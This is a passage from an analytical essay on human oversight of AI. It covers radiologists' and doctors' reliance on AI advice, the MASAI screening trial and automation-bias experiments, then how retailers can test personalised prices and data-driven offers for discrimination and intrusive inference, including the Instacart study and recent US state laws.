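In MASAI, most women in the AI group had their scans read by one radiologist, who saw a risk score and sometimes marks on the image. Women in the other group had two radiologists and no AI. Screening with AI worked at least as well, but because the trial changed both the number of radiologists and the use of AI, it cannot separate the effects of these changes or measure whether one radiologist corrects the AI. To measure correction, researchers would need to look at scans that the AI got wrong and record each radiologist's decision before and after seeing the AI's result.

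The trial shows that radiologists did not just follow the software. They had instructions to call back every woman whose scan was in the top 1% or so for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. They may not have been right in every case, but following the software would have produced many more false alarms.

Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may also have learned to use the software, or come to trust it more, during the trial. Detection was 20% higher with AI in an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, and 29% higher in the whole trial. Springer Medicine gives the interim counts as 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, and subtracting these from the totals leaves 94 and 59 among the last 26,000 or so women. Part of this larger relative gap comes from a lower detection rate in the group without AI, which learning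 to use the software cannot explain.

A newer version of the software could give different results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions on past scans from Norway. The newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave it to only about 45% of cancers that appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rules, a single radiologist would have read the scans for the other 55%, knowing that the software had not rated them high-risk. The upgrade would therefore have helped least with the cancers that readers had already missed.

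### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Researchers can test whether clinicians correct an AI by planting errors in its output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

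| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The results probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary screening, because almost a third of the later suggestions were incorrect, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

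As Diagnostic Imaging reported, the study also did not include readings without AI. If the radiologists would have rated 60% correctly without it, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by between 15 and 40. If they would have rated 80% correctly, correct suggestions made almost no difference, and the harm from wrong ones was larger. The experiment shows that radiologists followed wrong suggestions, but not how much accuracy they would gain or lose overall by using a system that is usually right.

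In a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that on cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Eye-tracking suggests a reason. With the prompts, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. But it does support letting radiologists search the whole image before any marks appear.

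### Why accurate predictions may add little

Radiologists can also make worse assessments by giving an AI too little weight. In an experiment published as a working paper in 2023, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the predictions did not consistently improve them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

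Suppose a radiologist is 60% sure of pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI gives 70% because of the same shadow. If she treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, she may become 80% sure, even though she has learned little. If the AI had instead detected a pattern she could not see, moving to 80% might be right. She usually cannot tell from the number which has happened. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases are better assigned to a radiologist alone or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

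It is hard to predict which radiologists an AI will help. Yu and colleagues, a team that included some of the same researchers, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks in 2024. Years of experience, speciality and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The AI's own errors mattered more. A hospital that wants to give the AI only to the radiologists it helps would therefore have to test them with the tool rather than decide from their CVs. The software in both studies is now old. A more accurate system would make fewer of these errors, but it would not necessarily make radiologists better at recognising them.

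### Doctors given flawed advice from language models

Newer experiments use large language models, which give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in summer 2025 in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

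Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases where the advice had no errors, it must have averaged about 62% on the other three.

The trial had no group without the course, so it does not show that training is useless. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. Doctors' susceptibility to wrong advice is not specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

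*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, let 72 doctors with AI training consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests, along with a green, amber or red light for each case. The colour was based on the average rating three other language models gave the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone.

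The warning light is promising because it directs a doctor's limited time to doubtful cases. But other models may detect a deliberate error more easily than a natural one, especially if all the models learned from similar medical texts and make the same mistake. In that case the light would be green even though the AI was wrong, and the doctor might check less carefully than without the light. A hospital should test the light on errors the AI has actually made before relying on it.

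Both trials used written cases. The best current models are newer than ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, so the trials are weak evidence of how often a doctor would now receive bad advice. They are better evidence of how doctors respond to bad advice.

### Detection after routine use of AI

Doctors who work with AI every day might also become worse at working without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez describes in detail, reported on four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps on the video during the examination. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

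Before, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Many people took this as evidence of deskilling, meaning that the doctors had lost some of their ability.

This was an observational study. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use the software, so the fall in detection could have other explanations. The patients in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Season, staffing or workload may have changed. The researchers adjusted for some differences between the two groups and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

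Even if the software did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who has become used to a prompt may search less actively when it is off, and she could correct that as soon as someone pointed it out. Losing the ability to recognise a flat adenoma would be more serious and take longer to correct. Three months of data cannot show which of these happened. A better study would compare these doctors with others who never had the software, over the same months, which is how Wang and Baiocchi propose to measure changes in skill.

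The fall is still large enough to take seriously, at six fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 100 examinations. But in a randomised trial of 685 patients, also in Sánchez's review, similar software raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the software running could therefore detect adenomas in more patients even if its doctors became worse at finding them unaided. The patients at risk are those examined when the system is down, or by a doctor who has moved to a clinic without it. A hospital could protect them by scheduling some sessions without the software and comparing each doctor's detection rate over time.

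### When the AI alone is more accurate

Some AI systems diagnose better on their own than doctors do with AI help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If such results hold for real patients, a law requiring a doctor to review every diagnosis could lead to more deaths.

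Suppose 1,000 patients have a serious disease. The AI alone would detect 920 cases, and a doctor who reviews its results would detect 880 because she overrides some correct findings. Requiring the review adds 40 missed diagnoses. If one in ten of those patients dies as a result, the requirement causes four deaths. The review also takes time the doctor could have spent on patients the AI can't help.

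The arithmetic is sound, and a general preference for human decisions is not a good reason to dismiss it. A patient who dies because a doctor overrode a correct result is no better off than one who dies because of a software error. Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled experiments also give reason to expect losses of this kind when the AI performs better than the human. But the argument assumes that the AI would do as well on real patients as it did in tests, and that the hospital has no better way to organise the review.

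The second assumption looks weak. Everett and colleagues used the same written cases as Goh and colleagues and, like them, a version of GPT-4. With the redesigned process, doctors scored 82% to 85%, compared with 87% for the AI alone, differences small enough to be due to chance. The study was too small to show that the doctors and the AI were equally good, but it suggests that much of the gap in the 2024 trial came from how the doctors used the AI. A hospital should try to improve its review process before abandoning it.

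### Unusual cases and selected tests

The argument that doctors are needed for unusual cases, where an AI has seen few examples, is less convincing than it used to be when the disease is merely rare. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that publicly available models working from admission notes were about as accurate as doctors. The models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

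The argument for human review is stronger when a case is unusual in ways the records do not show. A patient may have taken someone else's tablets, or a nurse may have attached the wrong scan. A doctor can discover this by speaking to the patient, but a doctor who reviews only the file is no better placed to do so than the software. This supports having someone see the patient, but it is a poor reason to require a doctor to sign off on the AI's recommendation.

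An overall improvement can also hide a loss in one category. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers in total than those working without it, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could be due to chance, but a hospital that looked only at the total would not know to investigate it.

How researchers select test cases raises a more basic doubt about the AI's advantage. In the trials with written cases, someone had already questioned the patient, examined her and chosen which facts to include. The AI's 92% score measures the reasoning that comes after this work. In ordinary practice, the AI would have to obtain the facts itself or rely on a doctor's notes.

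Tests can also include an unrealistic share of sick patients. The mammograms in MASAI came from ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, and Transpara gave its top score to 3,800 of them. Calling back all of these women on the software's score alone would have meant more than three times the trial's 1,110 callbacks. A hospital could set a higher threshold, but would then miss some cancers. MASAI did not test the software without a radiologist, so the trial supports using one reader instead of two for most women, but not relying on the software alone.

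Some systems do much worse in use than their developers expected. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis before anyone had tested it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. This is a good argument against letting an untested system act alone. It less clearly supports having doctors review each alert, because the doctors who received those alerts one at a time had not recognised the model's poor performance, which independent testing revealed.

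### Liability and consent

A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis if she follows a wrong AI recommendation, and a lawyer may accuse her of ignoring available evidence if she rejects a correct one. Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Defenders of mandatory review point out that it gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. A hospital or manufacturer can also accept liability by contract, as the maker of the eye screener did, so liability does not require a review of every case. A law should not drop the review requirement until someone else has accepted the liability. A doctor who remains liable for results she had no time to check will probably protect herself by agreeing with the software, which removes any benefit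 of her review.

Patients may also refuse to let software decide alone, even when it is more accurate. A competent adult can refuse a better treatment, and the same principle suggests she can ask for a human reading. To make an informed choice, she needs to know how often the AI and a doctor each miss her disease, and how long she would wait for the doctor. An unconscious patient in an emergency department can't make that choice, so the hospital has to decide for her in advance.

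MASAI offers some evidence of how many people object to AI in their care. The invitation letters told women about the study and let them opt out, and only 172 of 106,106 did. But opting out took some effort, and the women who took part knew that at least one radiologist would read their scan. A hospital that proposes to have AI read scans without a radiologist should expect more refusals and keep enough radiologists to read the scans of women who refuse.

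None of these replies justifies keeping the review forever. The case for requiring a doctor to check every result would be weak if a trial on unselected patients showed that the AI alone led to fewer deaths or serious harms than a well-designed review, someone accepted liability, and patients could choose. That evidence is more likely to come first from narrow tasks, such as screening for one disease, than from general diagnosis. Until then, a hospital short of radiologists can start by removing the second reader from low-risk scans, as in the MASAI trial.

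## Testing personalised prices and offers for discrimination

An employee who reads shoppers' offers one at a time will rarely notice discrimination. Suppose a retailer's software gives a discount to 30% of shoppers in one group and 24% in another. If the employee read 50 offers from each group, she would see, on average, about 15 discounts in the first and 12 in the second, a difference that could easily arise by chance. She also usually wouldn't know which group each shopper belonged to.

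Software can count the offers each group receives, but people have to decide what to compare, which differences are justified, and when to switch the system off.

### What to compare, and between whom

Comparing only final prices can miss differences in how a shop presents an offer. In the Instacart test, Groundwork Collaborative found that every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw the same bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Some shoppers therefore seemed to be getting a bigger discount at the same price. A retailer should compare final prices and discounts separately.

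What shoppers spend can also depend on which products they see first. Two people may face the same price for every brand of rice, but if the app lists the cheapest brand first for one and on the third page for the other, the second person will probably spend more. The retailer could check for this by comparing the average price of the first ten results shown to each.

The test should also count offers rather than sales. Sales records include only shoppers who accepted the price, so if high prices drive away many shoppers in one group, the price gap between groups will look smaller than it was.

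The groups compared should include those protected by local discrimination law, which typically covers race, sex, age and disability. A retailer may also want to compare richer and poorer areas, or combinations such as older women, but each extra comparison adds to the risk of a false alarm. In 20 comparisons at the usual 95% level, about one will show a statistically significant gap by chance even if the software treats everyone alike. The retailer should therefore choose its main comparisons in advance and check any surprising result on new data.

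Most retailers don't know their customers' race or disabilities. The simplest lawful way to collect this data for testing is to ask volunteers, explain why, and keep their answers out of the pricing system. In the EU, retailers will usually need explicit consent. Volunteers may differ from other customers, though. The alternative is to estimate which groups customers belong to, as US regulators have done with surnames and addresses to check lenders for racial discrimination. Such an estimate is itself sensitive, so retailers should take legal advice before making one.

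### A worked comparison

Suppose each of the two groups has 10,000 shoppers, so 3,000 in the first and 2,400 in the second receive the discount. The ratio of the two rates is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80, and the gap is 6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 10,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.8 to 7.2 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. If the second group had received discounts at the first group's rate, 600 more of its members would have had one.

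With 100 shoppers in each group, the same rates would give an interval from about −6 to 18 points, and the retailer could conclude very little. With a million in each, a gap of 0.2 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance, even though it affected only two shoppers in every thousand. The retailer needs to look at both the size of the gap and the interval.

The ratio of 0.80 may remind American readers of the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines that US agencies issued in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Meeting the rule does not protect retailers from liability, and even in employment a smaller difference can count as adverse impact. The rule would also be a poor cut-off here, because the ratio would have fallen below 0.80 if one fewer shopper in the second group had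 received the discount, while the uncertainty in the ratio runs from about 0.76 to 0.84.

### When an adjustment hides discrimination

Some differences between groups have a legitimate cause. For example, delivery to a remote farm costs more, and a shop may reasonably charge for it. The retailer can adjust for such a cause by comparing only shoppers who are alike in that respect. But if it adjusts for a proxy, a variable such as a postcode that stands in for a protected characteristic, it can hide real discrimination.

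In the table, the software looks only at whether a shopper lives in the north or south of a city.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers in the north | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| With a discount | 2,560 (32%) | 640 (32%) |
| Shoppers in the south | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| With a discount | 440 (22%) | 1,760 (22%) |
| All with a discount | 3,000 (30%) | 2,400 (24%) |

Within each half of the city, the two groups get discounts at the same rate. An analyst who adjusts for postcode will therefore report no gap, although the second group still gets 600 fewer discounts. She has shown only that any discrimination by the software happens through the postcode.

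What the analyst should adjust for depends on why southern shoppers get fewer discounts. If the reason is delivery cost, the analyst should adjust for what the courier charges. If southern deliveries cost 20 cents more and the missing discount is worth $5, cost explains very little of the gap. The analyst should be equally careful with purchase history, because a shopper who was offered fewer discounts last year probably bought less as a result. Adjusting for her purchases would then treat the old gap in discounts as a justification for the new one.

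Estimating group membership can distort the gap in these figures. Suppose the analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group and assumes that all northern shoppers are in the first and all southern shoppers are in the second. She would find a gap of 10 points instead of 6, because the software and her estimate both rely on postcode. Random mistakes make the gap look smaller. If 20% of the people in each estimated group really belonged to the other, regardless of where they lived, the gap would shrink to 3.6 points and the ratio would rise to 0.875, which could falsely reassure her.

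In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office-supplies chain Staples showed different prices on its website depending on the shopper's estimated location. Prices were usually lower if a rival's store was within about 20 miles, and the areas with lower prices tended to have higher incomes. In 2015 ProPublica reported that the Princeton Review charged from $6,600 to $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company attributed its prices to regional costs and competition.

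Delivery can raise the same problem even when everyone pays the same price. Bloomberg found in 2016 that, in several American cities, Amazon's same-day service excluded predominantly Black neighbourhoods, such as Roxbury in Boston, while serving the areas around them. Amazon replied that it had considered the number of subscribers and the distance to its warehouses, not race. It later extended the service.

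None of these companies needed to know anyone's race to produce the pattern. Competition and subscriber numbers are real business reasons, but they are not costs, and a retailer that adjusts for them must be prepared to defend that choice. It should report the raw gap beside the adjusted one, at least internally, so managers can see how much the adjustment affects the result.

### Who pauses the system

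Before it runs the test, the retailer should decide what result will trigger a pause, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to find the gap acceptable. Groundwork Collaborative quotes Instacart's claim that its pricing software can raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3%. For a shop that sells $10 million of groceries a month, switching off such software could cost up to $300,000 in monthly sales, so nobody whose bonus depends on those sales should make the decision.

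A pause can also hurt customers. If the retailer simply withdraws every discount, the groups become equal because everyone pays more. A clause that deals with both problems could read:

Each month the data team compares the final prices, discounts and search results that the system offers to the groups on our list. It reports every gap with its 95% interval, before and after adjusting for measured delivery and supply costs. It does not adjust for postcode. If the whole interval for the adjusted gap in discounts is above two percentage points, the head of customer fairness switches the system off within one working day. She can do this without anyone's consent, and her pay does not depend on sales. During the pause, every shopper sees the same price, which may not exceed the average paid in the previous month. She restarts the system only after recording the cause and the result of a new test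 that meets the limit.

The two-point limit is a placeholder. A retailer could justify a higher limit for a 50-cent coupon and a lower one for baby formula. In the worked example, the interval starts at 4.8 points, so the system would stop unless costs explained most of the gap.

### Three ways to collect prices

A retailer's own logs are the best evidence if they record each offer with its time, the standard price, the data used and the software version. With these records, the retailer, unlike an outsider, can run the software twice on the same shopper's data, changing only the postcode, to see whether the price changes. This test shows the direct effect of one variable but may miss the combined effect of several, so it supplements the comparison between groups.

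Outsiders can recruit matched shoppers to look at the same products in the same store at the same moment. Shops change their prices for everyone through the day, so if one shopper looked at noon and another at six, an ordinary price rise would look like personalisation. The method shows what offers real people receive, but not why the offers differ.

Automated test accounts can better show why prices differ. A researcher creates two accounts that differ in one respect, such as the device they use, and a third that is identical to the first. If the two identical accounts also see different prices, some of the variation is random, and the researcher needs many more accounts to separate it from personalisation. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), Hannak, Soeller and colleagues used accounts like these and results from more than 300 real users, and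 found some personalisation on nine of the 16 shopping and travel sites they examined. However, a new account lacks the years of purchases and locations that a retailer holds on a regular customer, and a site may recognise it as a robot.

### The Instacart test

Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit news organisation, ran five tests with matched shoppers in September 2025, four by video call and one in a conference room, and published the results that December. In each test, volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from one store to their carts and stopped before paying. The stores were three Safeways and two Targets. Only 193 of the submissions were usable, because many of the others had missing items, wrong sizes or the wrong store.

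For items with more than one price, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%. At the Safeway in Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total, $114.34, while others saw $119.85 or $123.93.

Whether these differences were surcharges or discounts depends on the normal price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw a box of Wheat Thins at $4.89, the highest price, and 8% saw it at $3.99. The high price was 23% above the low one. But Instacart told the researchers that most customers see the standard price, and if that was $4.89, the shoppers who saw $3.99 were getting about 18% off. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest basket totals and only 13% saw the highest, so the highest total looks more like a surcharge.

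Press reports and politicians often repeat the estimate that the differences could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. The researchers calculated this by applying the 7% to Instacart's figure of $17,424 for a year's groceries. The estimate fits a household that is always in the most expensive group. If Instacart reassigned shoppers at random from one test to the next, high and low prices would largely cancel out.

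The test could not show whether Instacart used personal data. Shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for each item, and in Saint Paul nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups. The screenshots would look the same whether Instacart formed these groups at random, as it says it did, or sorted people by their profiles.

The researchers found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' characteristics, even in regression models that considered several characteristics together. The study was more likely to detect a large gap than a small one. Suppose basket totals had a standard deviation of 3%, and the researchers compared half of the 193 shoppers with the other half. The margin of error would be about 0.85 percentage points, so they could easily miss a surcharge of 0.5%, or about $87 a year for the household in the estimate. They also could not test whether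 prices varied with data they had not collected, such as browsing history.

Instacart's denial also covered only the price experiments. The company acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Its website offered retailers tools to target offers by, for example, how close a customer was to a competing store, though this does not show that retailers used them. A test of the brands' promotions might have produced a different result from the test of prices.

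House Oversight Democrats soon wrote to Instacart's chief executive, Chris Rogers, about the five egg prices. The chairs of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, a group in Congress, called the practice "personalized price gouging", though the test had not shown this, and asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states to investigate. Instacart ended the price tests 13 days after the report came out. The FTC was investigating the company by then, according to International Business Times UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More* (2026).

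The test also helped build support for surveillance pricing laws. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey cited the $1,200 when she signed her state's law, according to WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act*. But if Instacart described its experiments accurately, these laws would not have stopped them, because randomly assigned prices are not based on personal data.

### Four state laws

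New York, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey have each enacted a different rule on prices set from personal data. The table relies mainly on the comparisons in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026).

| State | Scope | Ban or disclosure | Main exceptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Most businesses | Disclosure | Insurers and some financial firms | 10 November 2025 |
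| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet, and food delivery services | Ban on higher prices | Promotions, loyalty schemes, subscriptions, cost differences | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services; other businesses that sell online | Ban for retailers and delivery services; disclosure of increases for the others | Publicly posted discounts, loyalty schemes that customers choose to join, cost differences | 1 July 2027 |
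| New Jersey | Anyone who sells groceries, including household, beauty and pet products | Ban on personalised prices, higher or lower | Cost differences, uniform public discounts, loyalty schemes that customers choose to join | 1 August 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum says Connecticut's rules start on 1 February 2027, but it cites an earlier act. According to Greenberg Traurig, the rules are now in a later act that starts on 1 July. Yang's *Making Sense of New Surveillance, Dynamic, and Algorithmic Pricing Laws* also gives the July date.

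Customers learn different things from the two disclosure rules. A New York business must state that an algorithm set the price using the customer's personal data. Groundwork Collaborative points out that the customer does not learn which data the business used or whether the price went up or down. Yang finds it unclear whether the New York law covers discounts. In Connecticut, a business outside retail must say that it used the customer's data to increase the price, which gives the customer a reason to shop elsewhere.

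Maryland's ban prohibits charging a specific consumer a higher price. The legislature dropped wording that would have covered a group of consumers, so a shop that charged everyone in one postcode more might escape that part of the law, even though comparing groups would reveal the difference. A separate provision bars covered businesses from using data that identifies a protected characteristic, even by implication, if this denies someone an advantage that others receive. A postcode could count as such data where it closely tracks race. The state must give a business 45 days to correct a violation before suing.

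In New Jersey, customers can sue on their own behalf and may recover three times their loss. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks it is unclear how a court would calculate that loss. If 62% of shoppers paid $4.89 and 8% paid $3.99, a court would have to decide which price the customer who sued should have paid.

These laws ban practices or require them to be labelled, and none calls for human review. An employee's approval would not make a banned price lawful. New Jersey's definition includes prices that an algorithm only recommends, so a grocer can't avoid the law by having a manager approve each one.

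The laws also do not require companies to compare what different groups pay. A grocer could comply with all four by offering the same public discount to everyone who installs its app. Older customers without smartphones would still pay more, and the grocer would find out only if it compared the prices paid by different age groups.

The FTC proposed a policy statement on personalised pricing in August 2026. Greenberg Traurig reports that the agency does not believe it can ban the practice in all circumstances, but thinks a business may break the law if it does not tell customers how it uses their data to set a price.

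### The bills in New York and California

On 4 June 2026 New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the state's disclosure rule with a ban covering most businesses. Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign it on 19 November, according to Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*. She has until the end of the year to decide, and may get the legislature to promise amendments before she signs. If she signs, the ban will start 180 days later. Penalties would be up to $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Consumer Reports wants her to restore customers' right to sue, which legislators removed.

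On 12 November, New York City's council voted 44 to 5 for a bill to ban surveillance pricing. The bill becomes law after 30 days unless Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who supports it, vetoes it, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The ban would start a year later, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

California's bill, AB 2564, failed on 31 August, the last night of the session. Both chambers had passed it, but the Assembly did not vote on the Senate's version before the midnight deadline (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). Its supporters would have to try again in the session that begins in December. A California law on pricing algorithms took effect in January 2026, but it deals with rival companies coordinating their prices, not with shoppers'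 data.

### The case for personalised discounts

Retailers argue that they often use personal data to lower prices, and in some markets they are right. Suppose a product costs a shop $2, 100 customers would pay up to $5 for it, and another 100 would pay up to $3. At a single price, the shop makes a profit of $300 by charging $5 or $200 by charging $3, so it charges $5 and half the customers go without. If it can offer a $2 discount to only the second group, all 200 customers get the product, nobody pays more than before, and the shop's profit rises to $400.

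Now suppose that only 50 customers would pay $5 and 150 would pay $3. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns the most, $200, by charging $3. With personal data, it can charge the 50 customers $5 and the rest $3, which earns it $300, and only the shop gains. The software is the same in both cases, so settling the argument for discounts requires knowing what single price the shop would otherwise have charged.

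In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra used a field experiment at ZipRecruiter, a job-advertising site whose customers are employers, to study personalised prices. They estimated that these would leave more than 60% of customers better off than the most profitable single price, although customers as a whole would lose. They also found that the company could have raised profit by 55% just by choosing a better single price for everyone, and that personalisation would have raised that higher profit by another 19%. In Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul*, the sponsors of the New York bill blame personal data for the combined rise of 84%.

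Personalised discounts may not benefit the poorest customers. A shop has most reason to give a discount to someone who might buy elsewhere, and a person without a car or a nearby rival store has fewer alternatives. At Staples, for example, competition brought lower prices to richer areas. A retailer that defends its discounts as help for struggling families should be able to compare groups of customers and show that those families receive them.

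The dispute in New York is about which discounts the bill would still allow. The Business Council, the state's largest business lobby, has started a six-figure campaign against it, and grocers warn that they might drop their loyalty schemes. The office of Attorney General Letitia James, which helped to write the bill, replies that most schemes can continue. WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) describes a memo from her office that partly supports both sides. According to the memo, a grocer could still send coupons for items a family often buys, but could not offer a discount to persuade a shopper to buy something she has put in her cart.

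Ending that second kind of discount would cost some shoppers money, but it would also remove a reason to set the original price too high. Catherine Blakespear, a state senator who supported California's bill, warned about companies inflating prices and then artificially discounting them, and pointed out that shops offered coupons long before they had this data. Her point is persuasive for sales that anyone can use, but less so for a discount aimed at a customer who would otherwise go without, because a shop may be unable to afford the same discount for everyone.

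A retailer could test whether its personalised discounts are real. Before introducing them, it could keep a random 5% of shoppers on a single price, set as it would have been without the software. After six months, it could compare what the two sets of shoppers paid, both overall and within each customer group. The discounts were real if shoppers with personalised offers paid less for the same goods, but if they paid more, the retailer had raised its prices.

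## Checking personalisation for intrusive use of personal data

A retailer can give every group the same prices and discounts and still misuse what it knows about its customers. Suppose its software works out which shoppers are probably pregnant and sends all of them the same coupon for a pram. A comparison by race, age or income might show nothing wrong. But one woman has not told her family yet, and her mother opens the post. Another has had a miscarriage and gets a new coupon every week. To find this kind of harm, a reviewer has to check what data the system uses and what it infers from them, as well as who gets which offer.

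### What ordinary purchases reveal

In 2012 Charles Duhigg reported in The New York Times Magazine that a statistician at Target had found about 25 products that together suggested a shopper was pregnant. He started with women on the chain's baby registry, who tended to buy supplements such as calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks, and more unscented lotion from about the second trimester. Each of these products reveals little alone. When Target found that baby offers unsettled some customers, it printed them beside advertisements for unrelated products such as lawnmowers, so that the baby offers seemed to be there by chance. This made the mailing less alarming but also made it harder for customers to tell what Target had inferred about them.

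Halal or kosher food can similarly suggest a shopper's religion, and glucose test strips suggest diabetes. Staff at the FTC (2025) described how a shop might also use browsing to judge a customer's finances if she sorts products by lowest price, or infer that she is a rushed parent if she chooses fast delivery for infant formula. These examples were hypothetical, but some retailers do hold detailed profiles. In May 2025 Consumer Reports found that the grocer Kroger had profiled shoppers by income, family size and education, among other things, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*.

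Many new parents want coupons for nappies, as retailers can fairly point out. A shop can offer them these coupons by inviting all its customers to join a baby club. This will reach fewer people than guessing which customers are new parents, but those it reaches will have chosen to tell the shop they have a baby.

### How to review data sources and segments

The reviewer starts by listing every data source the system uses, including data the retailer buys or a software vendor adds. The FTC's staff found that some tools can merge records from loyalty schemes, booking systems, customer support and data brokers into a single profile. For each source, the list should show where the data came from and what the retailer told customers when it collected the data.

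She also lists every segment, meaning a group of customers the software treats alike. A segment the software formed by itself may be named only something like "cluster 14", so she needs to see which products and behaviour set its members apart.

The reviewer then asks whether customers would expect each use. A shopper who buys cat food expects offers on cat food, but probably doesn't expect a call to customer support to affect their prices. A simple test is to write the reason for an offer in one sentence, such as "You are seeing this because you bought a pregnancy test in March." If the marketing team would not print that sentence on the coupon, it should not use the data. Expectations are an imperfect guide, though, because people used to tracking may expect almost anything. The reviewer therefore also checks whether belonging to a segment reveals a sensitive fact.

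Finally, a named person approves or refuses the use before launch, and again whenever the retailer adds a data source. A segment of vitamin buyers reveals little until someone adds location data that include visits to a fertility clinic. Software that regroups customers every week can also change a segment without new data, so the retailer should repeat the test at least every few months. As with pausing a pricing system, the decision should not belong to someone whose bonus depends on sales.

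### Testing an unlabelled segment

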